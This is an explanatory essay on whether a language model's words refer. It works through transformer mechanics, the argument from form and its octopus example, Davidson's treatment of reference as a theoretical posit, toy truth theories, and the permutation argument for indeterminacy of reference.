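# Do a language model's words refer because of mechanisms inside it, or is their reference a theoretical posit?

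## What it means to say that a word refers, and what a language model is

Reference is the relation between an expression and the particular thing or kind it is about. "Barack Obama" refers to a man, "Kyoto" to a city, and "water" to a kind of liquid. Philosophers of language have argued for well over a century about what this relation consists in, nearly always with human speakers in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether "Paris" refers to the city when a chatbot gives it as the capital of France, though most people would assume it does. Those who think it does disagree about whether this is because of something inside the model, something in the history of the word, or only the usefulness of reading the output that way.

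### Reference and its neighbours

Philosophers usually define reference by its effect on truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) defines a theory of reference as one that pairs each expression with what it contributes to the truth or falsity of sentences. For example, "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false. Only the names differ, so the natural explanation is that they stand for different men. On the standard treatment, a phrase such as "is a Democrat" contributes a function that takes a person and returns "true" or "false". These contributions, called referents, combine to give a sentence its truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which it would be true.

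Two words can share a referent and still differ in meaning. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, the first as it appears in the evening and the second as it appears in the morning. People needed astronomy to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but not to know that Hesperus is Hesperus. The German logician Gottlob Frege said that the two names differ in *sense*, which is roughly the way an expression presents its referent. Reference is therefore only part of meaning, so showing that a model's words refer would not show that they have everything human words have.

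A word's referent can also differ from the one its speaker had in mind. A traveller who says "Paris" but means Prague is talking about Prague, even though the word refers to Paris. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this distinction to narrow their question. They ask whether the words a model produces refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

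Understanding is also distinct from reference, which seems to require surprisingly little of it. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence that says Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so the name in his message still refers to Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that spelled out the same sentence, the tracks would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's text or more like the tracks.

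A language model's skill with words does not settle whether its words refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates referential semantics, which ties words to the world, from inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, such as "she bought a car" implying "she bought a vehicle". Several researchers Søgaard surveys grant that language models have inferential semantics but deny that they have referential semantics.

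### Semantics and metasemantics

"The word 'Paris' refers to Paris" is a statement of semantics, the study of what expressions mean and refer to. Metasemantics studies what makes expressions have those meanings and referents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to the jobs of an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist can record which actions count as rude in a community, and can also investigate what about its members makes them subject to those manners rather than others.

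On one popular view, a name is simply a tag, with no meaning beyond the thing it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) points out that this view is a semantics for names, and that it still needs an account of what makes a name the tag of a particular thing.

Much of the dispute about language models is metasemantic, meaning that it concerns what makes words refer. Two people can agree that a model's "Paris" refers to the French capital but explain why in incompatible ways. They can also agree on what reference requires but disagree about whether models have it, because they disagree about what happens inside the models or whether the models belong to a community of speakers.

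### "Paris" inside a transformer

A language model is a mathematical function, computed by a neural network, that assigns probabilities to the possible next *tokens* of a text. Tokens may be whole words or fragments. For example, the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, start with random values. During training, the network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. After billions of such steps, the predictions are good. Developers then commonly adjust the parameters again so that the outputs match what human raters prefer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,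 2026) sometimes uses "LLM" more broadly, for large models that process code, images and tool commands as well as prose.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017. Suppose one of them receives the text "In Texas, the bus left Paris for Dallas and then drove back to", where "Paris" is a single token.

The model first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that each vector in Gaperon, an open model, has 4,096 numbers. The embedding comes from a fixed table, so "Paris" starts out with the same numbers whether the sentence is about Texas or France. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts.

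The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer has two parts. In the first part, *attention*, the vector at one position changes in the light of other positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. At the position of "Paris", each of several "attention heads" computes a weight for every token up to and including "Paris". The weights add up to one. The head multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by its weight and by a learned matrix, sums the results, and adds the sum to the vector at "Paris". "Texas" comes earlier in the sentence, so it can affect that vector. "Dallas" comes later and cannot. In the second part of the layer, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately and again adds its result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token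 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line, which in simplified notation is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. A vector like this, a list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input, is called an *activation*. Ferrando and colleagues use "activation" and "representation" interchangeably, but "activation" is safer here because people disagree about whether these numbers represent anything. Unlike the embedding, the activation at "Paris" depends on the text before it, so its values will generally be different in "In France, the train left Paris for Lyon and then went back to".

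The model predicts the next token from the last position, the one at "to", because that is the only position where attention can draw on the entire text. A final matrix turns the last activation at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", with a score of 5, and "Dallas", with a score of 3, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

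If the model completes them correctly, the bus sentence and the train sentence both end in "Paris". The token is the same, but a reader takes the first to mean a town in Texas and the second to mean the capital of France.

### The argument from form

The best-known reason for doubting that either output refers to anything comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They wrote when BERT and GPT-2 were the leading models, and by "language model" they meant any system trained only to predict strings. They defined *form* as whatever is observable in language, such as marks, pixels, bytes, or movements of the mouth. They defined *meaning* as the relation between a form and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey, where such intents are about something outside language. They concluded that a system that learns only from form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

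Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer the kind of praise B used to give. When a bear attacks and A begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful reply. Bender and Koller also gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!" They argue that the octopus's messages never meant anything and that A had been supplying the meaning.

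Current chatbots would do far better with the bear. That counts to some extent against the prediction that such a system must eventually give itself away, though these chatbots have also had training beyond the prediction of strings. But the core of the argument concerns what text can supply, and it survives a good imitation. Mandelkern and Linzen restate it for reference in particular, and it then comes to two premises:

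1. A language model receives nothing but form.
2. Form alone does not fix reference.

The sceptic therefore concludes that a language model's words do not refer. As Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, this restatement changes the subject slightly. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn the relation between words and what they mean, while the restated argument is about whether its words refer at all. Luke's case suggests that these two questions can have different answers.

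Both premises are somewhat plausible. The second seems nearly undeniable if "form" means only the arrangement of symbols, since the string "Paris" is the same in the bus sentence and the train sentence. The first is harder to defend for today's systems than for those of 2020. Many models now process images, and Bender and Koller allowed that text combined with perceptual or interactive data might let a system learn some meaning. Critics also object that even a model trained only on text takes in what people wrote about things, and that this history may matter even if the model has no access to it.

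### Three questions in one

*Mechanistic grounding* is the claim that a model's words refer at least partly because of identifiable internal states and processes. Nobody disputes that some mechanism inside the model produces the token "Paris", but this doesn't support the claim, since some mechanism inside a printer also produces its words. For the claim to have any content, it must be possible for a change inside the model to alter what a word refers to, or whether it refers, while the printed word and its history stay the same. A sceptic can't refute the claim just by describing the machinery, either. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some capacity merely because its workings can be described in humbler terms, such as linear algebra. For example, describing a piano as a set of hammers striking strings doesn't show that it can't produce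 harmony.

With the trivial sense out of the way, the question whether a model's words refer because of what is inside it still runs together three others:

- The *constitutive* question: are internal mechanisms part of what makes a model's word refer?
- The *evidential* question: does anyone need evidence from inside the model before saying that the word refers?
- The *explanatory* question: does it explain anything to say that the word refers, if one leaves the mechanisms out?

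Even if internal mechanisms are what make words refer, we may be able to tell that words refer without examining those mechanisms, so the constitutive and evidential questions can have different answers. People recognised water for millennia before they knew that being H₂O is what makes it water. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, observes that people decide that someone is talking about Paris without inspecting the inside of her head. They go by how she uses the name, what she distinguishes Paris from and which corrections she accepts.

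The constitutive question has three main candidate answers. The first is that a word refers because of the model's internal states. The activations behind "Paris" carry information about the city, and training shaped them to do so. This is roughly the proposal known as vector grounding. The second is that a word refers because of its history, the chain of uses that leads from the city through human writers to the model's training text. The third is best interpretation, the view that a word refers to whatever the best overall theory of the language assigns to it. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) develops this view, called interpretationism, for language in general.

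An imaginary machine shows how the answers to the three questions can differ. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a device, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to anything a questioner might type. Given the bus sentence, Blockhead retrieves "Paris", while a transformer computes the same word. Suppose that word history alone makes names refer. Then both outputs refer to the town in Texas, because both machines got the name from people who used it for that town. The machines' internal workings don't contribute to this, so the answer to the constitutive question is no. The answer to the evidential question is also no, because it is enough to know where the machines' words came from. But this shared reference doesn't explain why either machine printed the word, or why only one of them needs an astronomically large store of replies. Explaining those things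 requires looking inside the machines. Rhee similarly objects that appeals to word history connect the model's words to earlier human uses without showing how that connection guides what the model does.

If reference instead depends on internal states, the transformer's "Paris" may refer while Blockhead's does not. Since both print the same word, only evidence about their internal workings can distinguish them. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the suspicion that a model is a Blockhead as a hypothesis to test with experiments on the model's internals.

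Søgaard objects to the view, held by some philosophers, that a model's words come to refer only through fine-tuning on human feedback. Suppose a model was already so good that fine-tuning changed none of its parameters. On this view, its words would now refer, but those of an identical copy that skipped fine-tuning would not. Søgaard finds this absurd, given how often people copy and back up models. Someone who thinks the basis of reference lies outside the model can reply that their view implies such differences, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from.

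All of this assumes that there is a fact about what an individual word like "Paris" refers to, and that something must make it so. Holists about meaning object to taking words individually. The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further and treated reference as a posit, something a theory assumes in order to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right.

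## Reference as a theoretical posit

Davidson reached this view through a dilemma he set out in *Reality Without Reference* (1977). An account of truth seems to need an account of reference first, since what a name refers to helps determine whether a sentence is true. But the evidence for a theory of a language is what its speakers do with whole sentences. Words refer only in the context of sentences, so reference is a step further from the evidence than truth is. Davidson responded by treating reference as "a theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". A theory of a language can then use the notion without first explaining what reference is.

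### A truth theory in miniature

Davidson needed the notion at all because of a puzzle about learning. There is no limit to the number of new sentences a speaker can understand, and she has only a finite head to do it with. A *truth theory* would show how this is possible in principle. It is a finite set of axioms from which the truth conditions of every sentence of the language follow. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives one for a toy language. With cities in place of people, it looks like this:

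1. "Paris" refers to Paris.
2. "Kyoto" refers to Kyoto.
3. For any name N, "N is foggy" is true if and only if the referent of N is foggy.
4. For any sentence S, "Not: S" is true if and only if S is not true.
5. For any sentences S and T, "(S and T)" is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

By axiom 5, the sentence "(Paris is foggy and Not: Kyoto is foggy)" is true if and only if "Paris is foggy" is true and "Not: Kyoto is foggy" is true. By axiom 4, "Not: Kyoto is foggy" is true if and only if "Kyoto is foggy" is not true. Axiom 3 gives the truth conditions of the two simple sentences in terms of the referents of "Paris" and "Kyoto", which axioms 1 and 2 specify. So the whole sentence is true if and only if Paris is foggy and Kyoto is not. The derivation uses reference in its intermediate steps, but the final truth condition doesn't mention it.

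The result looks trivial only because the theory describes English in English. A truth theory for German, with the axiom "'Deutschland' refers to Germany", would be informative to an English speaker.

A theory of a language this small can do without reference. One could delete axioms 1 to 3 and state the truth conditions of "Paris is foggy" and "Kyoto is foggy" directly, which takes two axioms instead of three. But with a larger vocabulary, the theory that uses reference needs fewer axioms. Williams counts the axioms for ten names and ten predicates, which together form a hundred simple sentences. Without reference, a theory needs one axiom for each of these sentences and two more for "not" and "and", for a total of 102. A theory that gives each name a referent needs ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and the same two for the connectives, for a total of 22. With a thousand names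 and a thousand predicates, the totals would be 1,000,002 and 2,002.

The shorter theory also matches the way people gain and lose understanding. Someone who had learned the 22 axioms and then forgot what "Paris" refers to would stop understanding ten simple sentences at once. If she learned a new name, she would come to understand ten new ones at once. Someone who had memorised a hundred separate facts would not show this pattern.

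Still, 102 is a finite number, so up to this point reference is only a convenience. Quantifiers, such as "something" and "everything", change that. "Something is foggy" may be true because of a valley that has no name, so a list of facts about sentences containing names can't settle its truth conditions. The theory has to specify which objects "is foggy" applies to, whether or not they have names. Logicians call this relation *satisfaction*, so a foggy valley satisfies "is foggy". The truth theory for a language with quantifiers therefore apparently has to give semantic properties to parts of sentences.

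It is less clear which properties to assign to which parts of a sentence. The standard treatment, which goes back to Frege, gives referents to predicates as well as names. Davidson gave them only to names and other expressions that stand for single things. Both treatments yield the same truth conditions for every sentence of the toy language, but they disagree about whether "is foggy" refers to anything. Linguists may yet find technical reasons to prefer one treatment, but because the choice makes no difference to the truth conditions of any of these sentences, it is tempting to call reference a posit.

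### Building blocks or whole theories

Hartry Field had already defended the opposite order of explanation in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972). In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a formal language step by step, much as in the toy theory. Many philosophers thought that this made truth scientifically respectable. Field replied that Tarski had only reduced truth to reference and related notions, and that reference still needed explaining. Tarski had only listed what each name refers to: a German name refers to a thing if and only if the name is "Frankreich" and the thing is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the thing is Germany, and so on.

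Field compared this with a list that a nineteenth-century chemist could have made of each element's valence, the number that represents how the element combines with others: +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur, and so on. The list would have been correct but explained nothing. Scientists explained valence early in the twentieth century, when they found the features of atomic structure that determine it. If lists were enough, Field added, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch with her victims.

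Field looked to causes for the real explanation of reference. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had suggested that causal networks connect the Roman orator Cicero with our uses of "Cicero", partly through people passing the name on. Field did not think anyone could develop a purely causal theory, but he thought something of this kind had to be possible if we were to keep both physicalism (the doctrine that all facts have a physical explanation) and talk of reference. He also expected psychology and neurophysiology to help find "the mechanisms involved in reference". Davidson called this programme the *building-block* approach. It aims to reduce the truth of sentences to the reference of words, and then to reduce reference to something non-semantic, such as causation. Mechanistic grounding aims at the same kind of reduction for neural networks.

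Field argues that even if the word "refers" is clear, that doesn't show that reference fits into a physical world. He is answering something like the worry, which he attributes to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that "refers" is already clear because anyone who accepts "'Paris' refers to Paris", and the matching statement for every other name, knows how to use it. Field replies that "gene" and "valence" were also clear long before anyone reduced them to anything, but only the reductions showed that they fitted into a physical world.

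Williams reports that Davidson accepted this approach would work if someone could reduce reference to non-semantic relations. Davidson doubted that anyone could, but he did not explain why. Williams offers some reasons. It is hard to give a credible causal theory even for names of ordinary objects that people can see and touch. A complete theory would also have to cover names for numbers and unobservable particles, and words like "every", "quickly" and "or", where it is hard to say what they would be causally linked to. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't prove that a reduction is impossible. If someone succeeded, Davidson's concession would commit him to the building-block approach.

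His alternative starts from sentences. He imagines a *radical interpreter*, who sets out to understand a language with no prior knowledge of it. She records which sentences speakers accept and in what circumstances, and finds that they accept "Paris is foggy" when Paris is foggy. She then looks for axioms that yield such pairings for all their sentences. Suppose she tries the axiom "'Paris' refers to Kyoto" without changing the others. The theory now implies that "Paris is foggy" is true when Kyoto is foggy. This doesn't fit the evidence, so she discards the axiom. Evidence can therefore count against an axiom about a single word, but only in combination with the rest of the theory, and a compensating change to another axiom can make even a bizarre assignment fit.

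### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls reference a posit may be making any of these claims:

- The *testing claim*: evidence bears on what a word refers to only through the success of a whole theory of the language.
- The *exhaustion claim*: there is nothing more to reference than its role in such a theory. This is instrumentalism about reference, on which assigning referents is a device for deriving truth conditions and describes no further fact.
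- The *fiction claim*: "'Paris' refers to Paris" need not be true, so long as it is useful to reason as if it were.

A realist about reference can accept that we test an assignment of reference only through wholes. Physicists can't see electrons, but they conclude that electrons exist because theories that posit them correctly predict tracks, currents and spectra. Valence is an even closer parallel. Chemists inferred an element's valence from the compounds it formed, which is evidence about wholes, and later found that valence has a basis in the structure of single atoms. So testing an assignment only through wholes doesn't rule out that it describes something in the parts.

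In a 1990 article, Davidson himself held that reference in semantics is exactly analogous to unobservables in physical explanation. He also held that facts about reference explain the truth conditions of sentences once a truth theory is in place, but that the truth conditions come first in explaining why that theory is correct. In the same article, he wrote that the only question about the concepts of reference and satisfaction is whether they yield a satisfactory account of the use of sentences.

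Williams objects that physicists do not treat atoms like this. They posited atoms to explain facts about heat, but could also use them to predict a quite different phenomenon, Brownian motion, which is the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. Williams finds it unclear whether reference has ever similarly explained anything outside the theory that introduced it. If it hasn't, it lacks the kind of independent success that helped persuade physicists that atoms were real, and the comparison with atoms can no longer be used to answer the exhaustion claim.

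The fiction claim differs slightly from Davidson's own view. Faced with several theories that fit the evidence but contradict each other about referents, he said that each describes a different language, so all of them can be true. Williams suggests that he might have done better to give up on their truth. This suggestion follows Field's later view of mathematics, on which science may use mathematics that isn't true, as long as any conclusions it yields about the physical world would also follow without it. On this view, an interpreter may likewise use any truth theory that fits the evidence, and it doesn't matter if two such theories contradict each other.

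### Does reference explain anything?

The main objection to both the exhaustion claim and the fiction claim is that reference itself explains some things. Suppose two travellers want to get to Paris. Anna believes that the train at platform 4 goes there and boards it. Ben believes the same of the train at platform 5 and boards that one. Anna arrives and Ben doesn't, because her belief was true and his was false. The objector adds that her belief was true because the part of it that stands for a place refers to the city where her train was going.

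Testimony also seems to require reference. In an example from Field, a friend returns from Alabama and says there is a foot of snow on the ground there. You judge that he probably said something true, and conclude that there is snow in Alabama. It seems that you could learn about Alabama from him only because his word "Alabama" refers to it.

Williams sets out a reply on Davidson's behalf. Reference seems to explain things only indirectly, by helping to fix the truth conditions of whole sentences. To learn from your friend's report that there is snow in Alabama, you need the report to be true only if there is snow there. A theory that implies this will explain what you learned, whatever it assigns to the individual words. The same reply works for Anna, whose success depends on the truth conditions of her whole belief.

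The bottleneck does not prove the exhaustion claim. Field accepted the bottleneck in 1975, when he was still defending building blocks. He thought reference was a definite causal relation, and that people could have managed just as well with a different one, much as they could have driven on the other side of the road. But the bottleneck makes the exhaustion claim easier to accept. If only truth conditions depend on reference, philosophers can change their minds about reference without changing any of their other beliefs, as long as the truth conditions stay the same.

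Truth may not even be needed to explain utterances. Williams points out that a speaker's belief that a sentence is true explains why she utters it just as well as its actual truth does. But in the train example, Anna and Ben were equally convinced, so their conviction doesn't explain why only one of them got to Paris.

A better challenge to the bottleneck would be a case in which reference explains something without the help of a sentence. Williams adapts one from the philosopher Robert Stainton. A woman describes a seating plan by pointing at one chair after another and saying "the boss", "a representative from the faculty board", "Ada". Her audience learns who will sit where, although she has not uttered a sentence. If "Ada" by itself was enough for them to learn where Ada will sit, its reference directly explains what they learned.

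The defender can answer that she did utter a sentence, "Ada sits here", but left most of it unpronounced. Stainton rejects this, arguing that ordinary ellipsis depends on earlier words to supply what is missing, while a customer can walk into a shop and begin with "five red apples, please". Williams describes the question as empirical and contested. Most one-word chatbot answers would not help decide it, because the user's question supplies the rest of the sentence. If a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the chatbot replies "Paris", a reader can easily take the reply as short for "The capital of France is Paris".

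Speakers also have beliefs about what words refer to, and these beliefs seem to explain what they do. If a woman wrongly thinks that "Ada" is the chairperson's name, the mistake will affect everything she says using that name. Similarly, a dictionary seems to teach people what a word stands for, and they then understand many sentences that contain it. Williams considers the view that understanding a language consists partly in such beliefs. This view would be awkward for the fiction claim, because anyone who accepted the claim would be relying on beliefs that she also disowned.

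She might say that she only pretends that words refer. But Williams doubts that pretence can explain rational action, since wanting tea and pretending that a toy cup contains some doesn't give you a reason to take a sip. Alternatively, some process below the level of belief might give speakers beliefs about whole sentences directly. That would protect the fiction claim from the objection, but it would make dictionary learning seem oddly roundabout. The exhaustion claim faces less trouble here, because it allows the axioms to be true.

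### Semantics as modelling

Salis (2025), in *Model-Based Semantics*, extends this attitude from reference to meaning in general. Salis treats theories of meaning as models of linguistic behaviour, like the models scientists build, and places the properties that supposedly constitute meaning "in the model" and not "in the world". Davidson's interpreter still relies on truth, because that is where her theory meets the evidence. For Salis, truth conditions are one modelling choice among others. A truth-conditional theory models an assertion by its truth conditions, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". An *inferentialist* theory models "X is a dog" by the inferences it licenses, for example to "X barks" and "X is a mammal".

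Salis argues that both kinds of theory are formally adequate, that they give incompatible accounts of what meaning consists in, and that nobody has clearly refuted either. Philosophers of science have drawn an anti-realist conclusion from similar cases. When scientists make successful predictions with models that contradict each other, we cannot conclude from their success that all the models are true. Salis applies this reasoning to semantics and recommends choosing whichever model suits the purpose.

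This is a good argument against inferring that a semantic theory is true from its success, but a weaker argument that there are no facts about reference to discover. Physicists model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a set of shells for others, without concluding that nuclei have no structure of their own. Salis concedes that fields such as astronomy may offer more realist examples, but replies that realism has less to recommend it for linguistic behaviour, where scepticism and disagreement have lasted so long. The disagreement could also have lasted because the subject is hard.

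On Salis's view, people can mean things by their words and take others to mean things by theirs, but there is no further question of what constitutes those meanings. If this is right, internal mechanisms, word history and best interpretation are not rival answers to what makes a chatbot's "Paris" refer, because that question has no answer outside a chosen model.

### A language model's words under each claim

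The testing claim implies that when a language model completes the sentence about the Texas bus, an interpreter can't tell what "Paris" refers to by examining that word alone. She has to try out possible referents across many sentences, and she will find that the route makes no sense if "Paris" refers to the French capital. She can do this for a chatbot as well as for a person, but she has to decide what counts as a program holding a sentence true when it will write fiction, or argue for either side, on request.

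The testing claim is compatible with mechanistic grounding. The model's activations might turn out to fix what its words refer to, as atomic structure fixes valence. If a hypothesis about what the words refer to also predicted something about the activations that nobody could have inferred from the truth conditions of the model's sentences, reference would have independent support similar to what Brownian motion gave atoms.

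The exhaustion claim rules this out. Once a truth theory fits the model's sentences, there is no further fact about whether "Paris" refers to Paris. Researchers could still discover how the network produces those sentences, and a historian could trace the word back to the city, but neither would discover what makes the word refer. The argument from form loses its force too. Its premise that form alone does not fix reference may be true, but on this view nothing else fixes it either, beyond what the truth conditions of sentences require. The sceptic can still deny that a language model's sentences have truth conditions. The exhaustion claim does not address that objection, so the dispute would then be about sentences rather than words.

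If the fiction claim is right, people may treat a chatbot's "Paris" as standing for the city whenever this helps them, such as when looking up a train. Many people already talk about machines this way, speaking as if a chatbot's words referred while believing that they don't really. But the arguments for the fiction claim are about language in general, so they apply just as much to human speakers. Anyone who thinks that people's words really refer and that a language model's only seem to must identify something that people have and the model lacks. That requires an account of what reference consists in, which Davidson hoped to do without.

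## Whether the facts fix one reference scheme

Davidson's radical interpreter had to discard the axiom "'Paris' refers to Kyoto" only because she left the axiom for "is foggy" unchanged. If she changes that axiom too, she can keep Kyoto as the referent of "Paris" and still get every sentence right. The *permutation argument* generalizes this by showing how to turn one assignment of referents that fits the evidence into others that fit just as well. Quine, Davidson and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam all gave versions of it. If they are right and nothing else decides between the assignments, reference is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact settles which assignment is correct.

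### Three cities and two predicates

Suppose a language model answers questions about Paris, Kyoto and Cairo, using the predicates "is European" and "is a capital". It affirms "Paris is European", "Paris is a capital" and "Cairo is a capital", and denies the other three simple sentences. On the ordinary scheme, where each name refers to the city we would expect, all six answers are correct. To build a rival scheme:

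1. Choose a permutation, which is a rule that moves things around so that each place is filled exactly once. Call it f. It sends Paris to Kyoto, Kyoto to Cairo and Cairo to Paris, and leaves everything else where it is.
2. Move the names. If a name used to refer to a thing, it now refers to whatever f sends that thing to. So "Paris" refers to Kyoto, "Kyoto" to Cairo and "Cairo" to Paris.
3. Move the predicates to compensate. A predicate now applies to f(y) if and only if it used to apply to y. Of the three cities, "is European" used to apply only to Paris, so it now applies only to Kyoto. "Is a capital" used to apply to Paris and Cairo, so it now applies to Kyoto and Paris.

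Every sentence keeps its truth value:

| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Permuted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is European" | Is Paris in {Paris}? | Is Kyoto in {Kyoto}? | true |
| "Kyoto is European" | Is Kyoto in {Paris}? | Is Cairo in {Kyoto}? | false |
| "Cairo is European" | Is Cairo in {Paris}? | Is Paris in {Kyoto}? | false |
| "Paris is a capital" | Is Paris in {Paris, Cairo}? | Is Kyoto in {Kyoto, Paris}? | true |
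| "Kyoto is a capital" | Is Kyoto in {Paris, Cairo}? | Is Cairo in {Kyoto, Paris}? | false |
| "Cairo is a capital" | Is Cairo in {Paris, Cairo}? | Is Paris in {Kyoto, Paris}? | true |

Sentences built from these with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with quantifiers keep theirs too. For example, "Something is a capital but not European" is true on the ordinary scheme because of Cairo and on the permuted scheme because of Paris.

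Each sentence would also be true under the same conditions on both schemes. Suppose Japan moved its capital back to Kyoto. On the ordinary scheme, "Kyoto is a capital" would become true. On the permuted scheme, "Kyoto" refers to Cairo, but "is a capital" would now apply to Cairo, because f maps Kyoto to Cairo and Kyoto would be a capital. So the sentence would become true on that scheme too.

The recipe works for any permutation, so it can give a name any referent. Williams points out that the interpreter's evidence doesn't rule out a scheme on which "Aristotle" refers to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. Pointing doesn't fix the referent either, because "that", said while poking a ball, could still refer to the Titanic.

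Quine's best-known example divides the world into different objects instead of reassigning words among the same ones. Speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word could refer to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts or to brief time-slices of rabbits. Devitt (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains that Quine thought this uncertainty would remain even after a linguist had settled how to translate the whole sentence.

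### A discovery or a refutation

If the evidence doesn't distinguish the ordinary scheme from the permuted ones, it supports either all of them or none. Davidson accepted them all and concluded that no fact makes one of them the correct one. He gave up little by concluding this, since the schemes give sentences the same truth conditions.

His view that each competing theory describes a different language has the strange consequence that "English" names an infinite cluster of languages. "Paris" refers to Paris in one of them and to Kyoto in another. Williams objects that the speakers' behaviour and surroundings are the same for every language in the cluster, so they can't explain the difference in reference. Williams suggests instead counting a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable scheme. "Paris is a capital" is then true, while a claim that "Paris" refers to one city rather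 than another is neither true nor false.

Other philosophers think the result refutes any theory that leads to it. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) warns that such arguments threaten to reduce interpretationism to absurdity. We seem to be more certain that "Paris" refers to Paris, not to Kyoto, than of any theory about what fixes reference. But a defender of Davidson can reply that this certainty doesn't support the ordinary scheme. "Refers" is also a predicate, so the recipe can shift it along with the others, and "'Paris' refers to Paris" will still be true.

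Putnam drew the more alarming conclusion that a theory passing every possible test could never be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs his argument. Suppose that the only requirement on a scheme is that it make our total theory of the world true. Then, whatever the theory claims, some scheme will meet the requirement in almost any world with enough things in it. For example, if a model's whole theory were "Kyoto is European and Paris is not", a scheme on which "is European" applies to Kyoto and not to Paris would make it true. Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference.

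One can agree with Lewis about this and still side with Davidson. *Lewis on magnetism* stresses that Putnam's paradox is about whether whole sentences are true, not about what their parts refer to. Permuting the referents never makes a false sentence true, so the absurdity of a theory that can't be false doesn't show that words have determinate referents. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. In an example from Field, Newton's word "mass" doesn't clearly refer to either of two quantities that later physicists distinguished. Lewis thought this harmless because the two quantities have so much in common, unlike Paris and Kyoto.

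### Stricter derivations and simpler theories

The interpreter could try to exclude permuted schemes by being stricter about what counts as deriving the data. If she works through "Paris is a capital" step by step using the permuted axioms, she gets:

"Paris is a capital" is true if and only if there is some y such that f(y) = f(Paris), and y is a capital.

This is equivalent to Paris being a capital, but she needs a further step of reasoning about f to see that. A *canonical derivation* follows the grammar of the sentence and allows no further steps. She has an independent reason for this restriction. Without it, even the ordinary theory would imply that "Paris is a capital" is true if and only if Paris is a capital and everything is identical to itself, which is not what the sentence means. If she insists on canonical derivations, the permuted theory does not give her the result she wants.

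But Williams asks how the theorist knew which result she wanted. She observed that speakers accept the sentence when Paris is a capital, but they also accept it when there is some y such that f(y) = f(Paris) and y is a capital. If she starts from this second regularity, the strict test selects the permuted theory instead, so the indeterminacy remains in the choice of which regularity to start from.

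She might answer that only the first regularity is a law. If Kyoto had never existed, Paris could still have been a capital, but f could not have sent Paris to Kyoto, so the second condition would have failed. This answer works against some permutations, but not against one that sends each thing to something that exists whenever that thing does. For instance, f could send Paris to the set whose only member is Paris.

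Simplicity looks more promising, since scientists regularly prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, but it can break the tie only if some vocabularies are better than others for measuring it. The ordinary axioms are shorter and don't mention f, but their brevity depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. Suppose her language had a single word, "fapital", for anything that f sends a capital to. She could then write "'N is a capital' is true if and only if the referent of N is a fapital", which is just as short as the ordinary axiom. With a similar new name for f(Paris), the two theories would be the same length.

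### Lewis on naturalness

Lewis held that there are objective similarities and differences in nature, and that things and classes that match them are more eligible to be referents. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things. "Grue" things, which on one common definition are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, form a less natural class still, but a much more natural one than most classes, which have no pattern at all. On his view, the correct reference scheme is the one that best balances making our theory true against giving our words natural referents.

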